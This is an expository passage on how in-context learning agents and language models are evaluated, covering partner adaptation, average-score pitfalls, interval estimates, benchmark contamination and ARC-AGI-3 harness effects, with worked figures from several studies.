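Here a is the learner's action, b is the partner's action, and π(b | o) is the probability that the partner takes action b after observing o. A new partner changes P′ and so creates a new task under the formal definition, even though the kitchen and recipes stay the same. An agent that learns in context should discover what the partner does and adjust to it.

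For each kitchen layout, Jing and colleagues used 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a fresh agent with each partner and recorded its progress as data for Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. The test partners followed four types of hand-written rules, ranging from a partner that contributes very little to one that can do nearly everything alone. One test changed only the partners, while the other also used a new layout. The table gives the average returns, including those of AMAGO-Offline, a version of AMAGO-2's predecessor that trained on the same recordings to maximise reward.

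| Agent | New partners | New partners and new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Jing and colleagues write that the first two methods "frequently underperform random baselines" in both tests. The averages support this for new layouts, but the claim is too strong for new partners, where the two methods averaged below random actions in only one of the six layouts.

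Four of those layouts hardly test the learner, because the score depended almost entirely on the partner. With the most capable partner, both methods scored 40.0, while random actions scored between 35.2 and 40.0. With the two least capable partners, both methods scored 0. The other two layouts are more informative: both methods beat random actions in one and did worse than random in the other. In the first, called "demo wide", Algorithm Distillation averaged 5.5 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 9.1, compared with 0.2 for random actions. In the second, "test wide", they averaged −7.9 and −15.9, compared with 0.0. A score below random can come from a misapplied skill, since an agent that acts at random there probably never delivers a dish and so never incurs a penalty, whereas a trained agent has learned to deliver but may deliver the wrong thing.

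The learning curves are stronger evidence against adaptation. Almost all were flat, so the agents did no better after many episodes with a partner than at the start. Jing and colleagues tried longer contexts, larger models, a recurrent network and adding the partner's actions to the input. Some of these changes raised the scores a little, but none produced steady improvement across episodes. Jing and colleagues also report that the problem persisted with held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning, so the switch to hand-written rules can't be the only cause.

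They conclude that current methods struggle to infer how a partner behaves. That may be right, but their main experiments don't vary the number of training partners, and they use 80, far fewer than the more than 1,000 tasks that OmniRL needed. The layout test is even narrower, since each agent trained on one layout and was tested on a related one. In one new layout, random actions alongside the most capable partner earned 17.9, while the two methods earned 3.3 and 2.3. The trained agents were evidently getting in their partner's way, perhaps because they followed routines from the old layout. Training on a single layout did little to favor more general behavior.

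### Exploration, data and input formats

Polubarov and colleagues name exploration as the first of three limits on Vintix II. Since the agent does worse from a cold start than with demonstrations, they conclude that in-context learners are good at exploiting what they know but limited at exploring. That conclusion fits Meta-World, where demonstrations raised the average score on the new tasks from 0.18 to 0.58. But it doesn't fit the three new door tasks in Bi-DexHands, where scores with demonstrations were within 0.1 of the cold-start scores. An expert had already shown the agent where the reward was on those tasks, so it must have lacked something else, such as the ability to turn the demonstration into its own movements.

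The second limit is the amount of data. Vintix II trained on about 0.8 recorded steps per weight, while research on language models recommends around 20 words or word fragments per weight. Reaching that ratio would take about 26 times as much data. But the rule for language models may not carry over to control, where one step can contain hundreds of numbers. More recordings of the same 209 tasks also might not help with new ones, since what mattered for OmniRL was the number of distinct tasks. Polubarov and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they blamed the first Vintix's failures on the small number of tasks.

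The third limit is that Vintix II's inputs and outputs have a fixed format, so it cannot attempt a task in an entirely new domain.

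## What can an average score hide?

With demonstrations in its context, Vintix II averaged 0.58 on the five held-out Meta-World tasks, but it scored nowhere near 0.58 on any of them. These are the task scores that Polubarov and colleagues list:

| Task | Prompted | Cold start |
|---|---|---|
| `bin-picking` | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| `box-close` | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| `door-lock` | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| `door-unlock` | 0.9 | 0.2 |
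| `hand-insert` | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The prompted agent came close to the demonstrator on three tasks and did no better than random on two, but a reader who has only the mean might think it got about halfway on every task. In both of the failed tasks, the arm has to pick something up and carry it (an object from a bin, or the lid of a box). The agent can grasp things, since it scored 1.0 on the training task `pick-place` with demonstrations, so perhaps it couldn't apply that skill to new objects. This is only a hint, because it rests on two tasks, and a reader couldn't get it from the mean.

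From a cold start, two thirds of the total comes from `door-lock` alone.

### The case for the interquartile mean

Polubarov and colleagues report the interquartile mean for whole domains, following Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021). The earlier group argued for it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, partly because the mean and median can both mislead. A few extreme tasks can dominate the mean. If an agent scores 0.5 on 24 games and 50 on one, its mean is 2.48. The median can hide failures, because almost half the scores can fall to zero without changing it.

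*Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes the interquartile mean as the average of the middle half of the runs, pooled across all seeds and tasks. It uses far more of the data than the median does, so it varies less when there are only a few runs per task, and unlike the mean, it can't be distorted by a single extreme result.

The interquartile mean drops the most extreme runs, which works well for noisy seeds. If one run in ten collapses for reasons unrelated to the task, dropping it gives a better idea of what the method usually does. But when scores vary more between tasks than between seeds, the procedure drops tasks. In the prompted Meta-World results, the reported spread between runs is at most 0.01, while task scores range from 0 to 1. With four runs of each of the five tasks, it removes the lowest five runs and the highest five. These include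 all four runs of the worst task, so Vintix II's interquartile mean would be the same even if it had scored −10 on `box-close`.

An agent could fail 11 of 45 tasks completely, score 1.0 on the other 34, and still have an interquartile mean of 1.0. Something like this happened on Meta-World's training tasks, where Vintix II's cold-start scores have an interquartile mean of 0.85 but a mean of only 0.71. The 11 lowest scores, all 0.4 or less, don't count towards the 0.85.

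An average score can also hide successes. In Kinetix, the interquartile mean leaves out the only held-out puzzle that Vintix II solved. In Meta-World from a cold start, it leaves out `door-lock`, the only task where the agent got more than halfway.

### Three tasks in ControlGym

ControlGym has three test tasks, which makes the choice of average matter even more. Vintix II scored 1.0 on all of them with demonstrations. From a cold start, it scored 1.0 on the aircraft and the cable but −4.5 on the Schrödinger equation. The table combines the scores in four ways. Polubarov and colleagues don't list individual runs, so the third row assumes four runs per task, each with that task's printed score.

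| Method | ControlGym, cold start | Meta-World, cold start | Meta-World, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the task scores | −0.83 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Interquartile mean of the task scores | −0.83 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Interquartile mean of all runs | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Median of the task scores | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the second row, a quarter of three scores is less than one score, so nothing drops out and the result is the ordinary mean. The third row has 12 runs, so the lowest three and highest three drop out. The remaining six are five runs at 1.0 and one of the four Schrödinger runs, and their mean is (5 − 4.5)/6 = 0.08.

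One lucky run can change the score of a whole domain. The remaining Schrödinger run would be the best of the four, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. The reported spread is 1.49. Runs of −6.4, −5.0, −4.0 and −2.6, for example, would have about that spread, and the pooled result would then be 0.4.

Polubarov and colleagues report that a cold start matched prompting in eight domains, including ControlGym. The printed ControlGym scores don't support this. The prompted result is 1.00 under every method, but for the pooled cold-start result to reach even 0.9, the best Schrödinger run would have to score 0.4, which exceeds −4.5 by more than three times the printed spread. Only the median agrees with the claim. The published chart may use other runs or combine them differently.

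The next table gives both averages for the domains where the choice matters most, again treating all runs of a task as equal.

| Domain | Mean, prompted | Mean, cold start | Interquartile mean, prompted | Interquartile mean, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Bi-DexHands | −0.16 | −0.38 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| ControlGym | 1.00 | −0.83 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| SinerGym | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
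| Kinetix | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

In the other five domains, the two means differ by at most 0.06. SinerGym is a borderline case. Demonstrations raised its mean by 0.20 but its interquartile mean by only 0.11, because two of the tasks they helped most, with cold-start scores of −0.1 and 0.4, are in the quarter that the interquartile mean excludes.

### How the reference scores distort the result

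The Schrödinger task has another problem, which no choice of average can fix. Its returns are costs with a minus sign. The random policy's return is −6,300,000 and the demonstrator's is −2,147. Suppose an agent gets −60,000, which is 28 times the demonstrator's cost. Its normalised score is

(−60,000 + 6,300,000) / (−2,147 + 6,300,000) = 0.99

Rounding makes this worse because the tables give only one decimal place, so a printed 1.0 could be any score from 0.95 upwards. On this task, that includes a return of −317,000, which is 148 times as negative as the demonstrator's. On the aircraft task, where random behaviour gets −67,000 and the demonstrator gets −0.5, it could include a return thousands of times as negative as the demonstrator's.

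Vintix II could be expected to perform somewhat worse than the ControlGym demonstrators, because those controllers can read the environment's hidden internal state and it can't. The scale is too coarse to show whether it did, so Vintix II may have matched the controllers almost exactly or only avoided failing badly.

For costs that span several orders of magnitude, a logarithmic scale is more informative:

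log(random cost / agent's cost) / log(random cost / demonstrator's cost)

This scale still gives 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the demonstrator, but the agent with a return of −60,000 now scores 0.58. The cold-start score of −4.5, a return of about −35 million, becomes −0.2. The failure no longer outweighs the other two tasks in the average, though the agent still did several times worse than random.

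A reference score that changes between papers can also cause distortion. In Meta-World's `reach-wall`, the demonstrator's return is 748 in the first Vintix paper and 602 in the second, although this isn't one of the demonstrators the researchers retrained. The change to fixed goals may be responsible, or the difference may just be noise, since the demonstrator's returns vary a lot in both papers. Vintix II's score of 1.2 on this task corresponds to a return of about 691. With the first paper's reference scores, the same return would give a score of 0.90.

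### Baselines from other papers

To compare the first Vintix with REGENT and JAT, Polubarov and colleagues took REGENT's and JAT's scores from those agents' papers, which had normalised them with JAT's demonstrators. But for Vintix they had replaced seven of the Meta-World demonstrators because the originals were too noisy or performed badly, so on those seven tasks Vintix was scored against different demonstrators from the other two agents. They point out that better demonstrators lower Vintix's normalised scores relative to the others, and they accept this because they want to measure how well an agent matches its demonstrator.

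On `disassemble`, one of the seven, REGENT scores 2.24, Vintix 1.00 and JAT 0.17, with a spread of 3.91 for JAT. We would expect such odd scores if the original demonstrator barely beat random behaviour, because small differences in return would then produce large differences in score. REGENT's 2.24 could easily represent a lower return than Vintix's 1.00.

The same list of REGENT scores casts doubt on a later comparison, in which Vintix II had a cold-start score of 85% on the Meta-World training tasks, 3% ahead of REGENT. That 85% matches the interquartile mean of Vintix II's task scores. REGENT's listed scores on the same 45 tasks have a mean of 0.82 and an interquartile mean of 0.87, so the comparison seems to use the interquartile mean for Vintix II and the ordinary mean for REGENT. If so, REGENT was ahead on both measures, with an interquartile mean of 0.87 to Vintix II's 0.85 and an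 ordinary mean of 0.82 to 0.71. Vintix II still did well to get this close without demonstrations.

The list also includes the five held-out tasks, on which REGENT scored between 0.67 and 0.93. These scores average 0.83, which is too high to be consistent with the later report that Vintix II beat REGENT by 8.2% on these tasks. They probably come from a test with more than 25 demonstrations. Even so, REGENT did reasonably well on both tasks that Vintix II failed completely. Two agents with similar averages can have different weaknesses, so for someone who needs a robot to close boxes, the score on that task is more useful than the average.

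### Picking the best attempt afterwards

The first Vintix paper reports the agent's score on each training task at the "optimal number of shots", the number of practice episodes after which the agent did best on that task. Nobody knows this number in advance for a new task.

Choosing which episodes to report after seeing their scores inflates the result, just as picking the best of several equally good designs does. Suppose an agent's true score is always 0.50 and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.20. The best of ten episodes will average about 0.81. Polubarov and colleagues reduced this effect considerably by averaging 100 episodes once the agent had reached its best level. If those episodes were independent, the standard deviation would fall to 0.02, and the best of ten such averages would be only about 0.53. However, the reported score still leaves out any later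 decline, and the other agents in the comparison didn't get the same choice. Agarwal and colleagues similarly object to comparing the maximum score reached during training with scores from the end of training.

The same paper gives Vintix's score on `door-unlock` as 47% of the demonstrator's in the text, but as 0.21 ± 0.26 in the full list of results. This discrepancy may have a related cause, as the 47% could describe one good run or the best stretch of a run. It also equals 0.21 plus 0.26, which may be a coincidence.

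Researchers could avoid the problem by fixing the number of practice episodes beforehand, or by choosing it on the training tasks and using it unchanged on the test tasks. Publishing the whole curve would let readers pick the point that suits their purposes.

### Uncertainty over seeds and over tasks

Reinforcement learning results vary with the network's starting weights, the order of the data and chance events in the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. Vintix II uses four seeds, but they appear to be four test runs of one trained model. They show how much that model's behaviour varies, but not whether a second model trained the same way would fail the same tasks.

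Researchers usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They draw a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, and calculate its average. They repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) explains that researchers who report interquartile means normally use a stratified version, which draws the same number of runs from every task. The tasks therefore stay fixed and only the runs vary. For Vintix II's prompted mean of 0.58, the runs are so alike that a stratified interval would be less than 0.01 wide.

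That interval is right for estimating how this model would do if someone ran it again on the same five tasks. It doesn't cover how the agent would do on other new tasks, which is the more interesting question and requires resampling the tasks.

With five tasks, this is easy to do exactly. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five scores with replacement from 0.0, 0.0, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The mean is 0 in the 32 cases where every draw is a failed task, and 1.0 in the 32 where every draw is a task with a score of 1.0. The middle 95% of the means runs from 0.18 to 0.98, over 80 times as wide as the interval for seeds. For the cold-start scores, it runs from 0.02 to 0.40.

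These two intervals overlap, but both tests used the same tasks, so it is better to resample the differences. With demonstrations, the five scores changed by 0.0, 0.0, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The average gain is 0.40, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.72, which is fair evidence that demonstrations help on tasks like these. The interval could not have included a negative value, though, because no score fell and resampling can't add kinds of task that are missing from the original five.

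*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says the bootstrap generally needs more data points to give a tight interval, and suggests checking whether a more powerful method, such as Student's t, fits the data. Student's t would give an interval of −0.08 to 1.24 for the prompted mean here, but it works best for roughly bell-shaped data, and these scores are all close to 0 or 1. The benchmark's designers also chose the five tasks rather than sampling manipulation tasks at random, and two of the five involve a door lock. Any interval from so few tasks is rough and probably optimistic.

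Comparing ten domains adds to the uncertainty. If the two modes were equally good everywhere and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For ten domains, each interval would need to cover 99.5% instead of 95%. The interval for the prompted Meta-World mean then runs from 0.00 to 1.00, and the interval for the gain from demonstrations starts at 0.00.

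### What to report with the average

Most of these problems were found only because Polubarov and colleagues published a score for every task, which also makes errors easier to find. In the text of the first Vintix paper, the agent scores 0 on the two-handed task it has no input layer for, but the list of results has 0.95 ± 0.03. The row above has exactly the same entry, so this is almost certainly a copying mistake. Including that number in an average over the five two-handed test tasks would have raised the result from −0.37 to −0.18, and nobody could have traced the reason.

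A paper should also print the raw returns of the agent, the random policy and the demonstrator, so that readers can recalculate the scores with a different demonstrator or on a different scale. Both Vintix papers print the returns of the random policy and the demonstrator, but give the agent's result only as a normalised score. For the ControlGym tasks, one decimal place in that score isn't enough to recover the agent's return.

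An average over training and test tasks can also hide the gap between them. Fang and colleagues cite success rates for FastWAM of 77.8% in clean scenes and 1.9% in randomised ones. These average about 40%, the same as for a policy that succeeds 40% of the time in both. On Meta-World, Vintix II's mean training and test scores differ by 0.42 with demonstrations and 0.53 without.

In ControlGym, whether Vintix II appears to do better on training or test tasks depends on which average is used. From a cold start, its mean score is −1.14 on the nine training tasks and −0.83 on the three test tasks, so it appears to do slightly better on the unseen ones. The interquartile means are 0.98 and 0.08, which suggests a severe failure to generalise. The averages disagree because the agent failed badly on one training task, `aircraft_6`, with a score of −17.5, and on one test task, the Schrödinger equation.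 The interquartile mean completely excludes the one failure among the nine training tasks, but the one among the three test tasks still affects it.

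## How can new tasks be tested when the training data are unknown?

Polubarov and colleagues published the list of tasks that Vintix II trained on, so anyone can check whether a test task closely resembles one of them. Outsiders can't do this for agents built on the leading large language models, because the companies that train those models don't disclose their data. A test published online may be in the training data, along with its solutions or thousands of similar problems. Researchers call this *contamination*.

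A test score alone rarely reveals whether some of the test leaked into the training data. If 20% of a test has leaked, and a model gets all of that part right and 60% of the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. A slightly better model could get the same score with no leak.

Occasionally a model's own reasoning gives evidence of what it trained on. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks whose puzzles are grids of coloured cells, with each colour stored as a number. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code, yet the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. It had very probably trained on ARC puzzles, though not necessarily on the ones in the test.

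### Tasks written after training ended

A model can't have trained on a task written after its training data were collected. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore recorded the publication date of each programming-contest problem in *LiveCodeBench*, so that researchers can compare a model's results on older and newer problems. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems published since September 2023, which suggests that some of the earlier ones were in its training data.

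Such comparisons need many problems. In the example above, the model would score 68% on the old test and 60% on a fresh one. With 200 problems in each, the standard error of that eight-point gap is almost five points. The gap may also arise because the newer problems are harder.

A recent task can still be familiar to a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The win is good evidence that the model can handle new situations, but the game is a sequel, and players had been writing about the original for years, so much of the strategy may have come from the model's training.

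New tasks also become less reliable as tests once they are public, because later models may have been trained on them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the newest benchmark in the series. Two of the models tested, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were released after the games. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but they acknowledge that a model could still recognise a game from how it looks or behaves.

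### Altered rules

Researchers can change a rule in a familiar task instead of writing a new one. The memorised answer is then wrong. The reversed bandits and swapped labels described earlier work this way. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used this method on 11 tasks, including addition in base 9, a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

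In base 10, 46 + 35 = 81. In base 9, the units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the answer is 82. A model that answers 81 has fallen back on base 10.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 but much worse in base 9. Across the 11 tasks, models usually did better than chance under the altered rules, so they weren't just reciting. But they did consistently worse than under the normal rules.

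One possible reason for the drop in performance is that a model misunderstands the altered rule. To check, the researchers added comprehension questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. A model that knows that 50 comes after 48 has understood the basic idea, but it may still make mistakes because it has had little practice, as would most people who learned arithmetic in base 10. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which also suggests that practice matters. The drop therefore shows that the models' skill depended partly on familiar conditions, but it doesn't show that they had memorised the sums.

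Passing a test of addition in another base is also ambiguous, because a model can convert both numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the result back. It would then be combining skills from training, which is useful, but it wouldn't have learned a new kind of arithmetic from the prompt.

These results are from 2023 models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics by July 2026, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Such a model would probably solve two-digit sums in base 9 easily, so a useful test would need much stranger rules.

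### Refilled templates

A milder change keeps the rules and replaces the details. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling each template 50 times gave 50 versions of the 100-question test. A model that had memorised the original answers should do worse on the new versions.

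Most models scored lower when the names and numbers in the problems were changed. The drop ranged from almost nothing for GPT-4o to about nine points for a small Mistral model, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 versions. The small model Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best version than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

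Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) disputed this in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, arguing that chance could explain most of the variation between versions and that the drop from the original questions wasn't statistically significant for most individual models. A rough calculation supports them. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points, more than the 15-point gap for Phi-3.5-mini. The original test also has only 100 questions, so the baseline score is uncertain by several points too.

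They also pointed out that the new numbers tend to be larger. Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls, leaving 52. If the numbers are changed to 38 trays, 47 rolls per tray and 629 sold, the answer is 1,157. The reasoning is the same, but a model working without a calculator is more likely to get the multiplication wrong. A fair comparison would keep the arithmetic equally hard.

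*GSM-Symbolic* also reports a result that noise can't explain: accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points when an irrelevant remark was added to the questions. In the best-known example, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. They may have reasoned badly or misread the question, since school problems seldom mention a number that doesn't matter. The error isn't clear evidence of memorisation, because the remark doesn't change the answer, and a model that recalled the original answer would have been right.

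The irrelevant remarks still lowered the score of OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in that study, by about 17 points, but the model scored above 90% on the refilled templates. By the end of 2024, changing only the names and numbers was no longer enough to distinguish between the best models.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write more than a thousand new problems from scratch, matching GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest scored only slightly lower. A few models had probably overfitted to GSM8K, but leaked questions were not the main reason the leading models did well on it.

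### Private test sets

If the organisers never publish the test, no one can train on its questions. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both used private puzzles for their official scores. The ARC Prize Foundation still believes that training on enormous numbers of similar puzzles prepared models for the private ones. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, little in the private set is new to the model.

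OmniRL showed that such training doesn't have to produce memorisation, but a good score on tasks similar to the training tasks is weak evidence about tasks of a different kind. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. This rise is hard to interpret for the same reason, since developers prepared their competition entries for these puzzles.

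For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation addressed this problem by making the private tasks deliberately different from the public ones. The benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and share few mechanics with the public games. Of the private games, 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet. This carries a small risk of leaks, since the games pass through the companies' servers. The other 55 are for a competition and go only to a very small number of partners.

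To keep the games distinct, the designers asked whether a single program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is one of the few explicit measures of novelty in these benchmarks. Applying it to the games and puzzles in a language model's training data would require access to those data.

### Games without instructions

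Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, but is not told what these do or how to win. Each game has several levels, of which the first is easy and later ones combine the mechanics the player has already discovered. The designers avoided words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

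The score rewards players for finishing levels in few moves. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels of which the agent completes the first k:

score = min(Σ l / W, Σ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) / W), with W = 1 + 2 + … + L

Both sums run over the completed levels, from l = 1 to k. The agent took aₗ actions on level l, and a fairly good first-time human player took hₗ. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes the first three in as many actions as the human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. An agent that learns the game slowly can therefore still get a low score.

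When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48%.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%. *DiG-bench* (2026) casts doubt on whether these scores show that the models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. It rebuilt five of the public games as text, following the logic of the originals as closely as possible but using short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without being told the rules. The text versions aren't exact copies, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and completing a level is easier than completing it efficiently. Still, the format or the test setup must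 have contributed a lot to the low official score.

### How much does scaffolding matter?

A language model needs a *harness* to play a game. This is software that shows the model each frame, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. A harness can also contain a lot of human knowledge about the games. To show this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For this reason, the foundation never puts scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

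Less extreme harnesses have the same weakness. The foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses with access to only three public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. A harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, TR87, but left it at 0.0% on another, BP35. The harness apparently supplied a strategy that helped in TR87 but not in BP35. The foundation's inference that the models had no trouble perceiving the games may be too strong, because a well-chosen strategy can make up for weak spatial reasoning, and the text versions in *DiG-bench* suggest that the format mattered.

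A harness can raise a model's score without adding human knowledge of the games. The official setup deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and its brief notes on them, but it had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises the conversation when it gets too long. These are the normal settings in OpenAI's products, and they contain no hints about the games. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

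Under the original setup, the same model scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard, so it did better on public games than on private ones. This gap isn't evidence of memorisation, because the foundation deliberately made the public games easier, but it does complicate comparisons between models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model beat Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. However, the 30.2% appears to be an official score on semi-private games, so the two models probably played different games under different conditions.

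The foundation has since added a second official setup, the *provider adapter*, which preserves a model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The table shows official scores roughly in order of model release. The scores come from the foundation, OpenAI and, for the most recent models, Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
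|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from half a percent to 100% in about eight months. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. In the competition on the 55 fully private games, the winning system scored 72.56%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others because competition entries run offline on limited computing power.

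Comparing the two setups also serves as a control experiment, similar to switching off an agent's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. The weights were the same, so the roughly 36 extra points must come from what the model could carry from one move to the next. If it had known the games from training, losing its earlier reasoning in the standard setup should have lowered its score much less. This gap is better evidence of in-context learning than the perfect score is.

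### Why a perfect score leaves the question open

A model that uses the context well may still have been trained extensively on similar tasks. ARC Prize writes that the games "can't be memorized" because the test set is hidden. That is fair for individual games, apart from the small risk of leaks, but a model could still have been trained on thousands of games in the same format. All the models that did well came out after the format was public, and the companies haven't disclosed whether they trained on such games. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can only exclude those it knows about.

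An experiment by the software company Agno illustrates how much prior knowledge can help. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 after reading notes that GPT-5.6 had written about those games. Agno rightly presents this as a way to make small models cheaper and better, but it also shows how contamination can raise a score. If similar notes had instead been in the undisclosed training data, the score might have been just as high, and nobody outside the company that trained the model could have explained why.

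Speed isn't enough to distinguish learning from recall either. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but it may have learned the rules from very little evidence or started with a good idea of what they would be. A record of its moves could help. An agent that is learning has to try actions whose outcomes it doesn't know, at least on the first level. If an agent goes straight for the goal in a game without instructions, it has probably encountered something similar before.

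ARC Prize examined how GPT-6 Astra played and found that it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. That looks much more like working out a game than replaying one. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but considers its robustness the key unanswered question. Writing down rules in a compact notation may itself be a habit from training, given how much mathematics and programming these models are trained on. The model would then be using a familiar method to find the rules of a new game.

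### Improvement within one context

Another way to deal with unknown training data is to measure how much a model improves during the test. Chen and colleagues did this with their series of FrozenLake maps, in which the buttons have no labels. No training data could reveal how the buttons are assigned in a particular test. Performance on the first map shows roughly what the model can do with its existing knowledge, and improvement on later maps shows what it has learned.

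They also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to improve over such series of tasks and tested it in simulated science and engineering environments. It earned higher rewards on later tasks, clearly outperformed the newer Qwen3.8-27B, and came close to the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of environments outside this training. A model's ability to learn from its context is thus partly trainable, and two models with equal knowledge can differ in it.

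This method needs tasks that a model can't solve on its first try. If models have already mastered a benchmark, their scores on it can't show whether they are learning, which was also the problem with Vintix II's near-perfect first episodes.

Hiding a random fact also tests only whether a model can find that fact. With ten buttons instead of four, there would be more than 3.6 million assignments, far too many to practise one by one. But a model could handle all of them with the same routine of pressing each button once and recording what happens. Anyone who knew the training data could check whether the model had already learned that routine. Without the data, increasing the number of possible assignments doesn't show whether the routine is new to the model.
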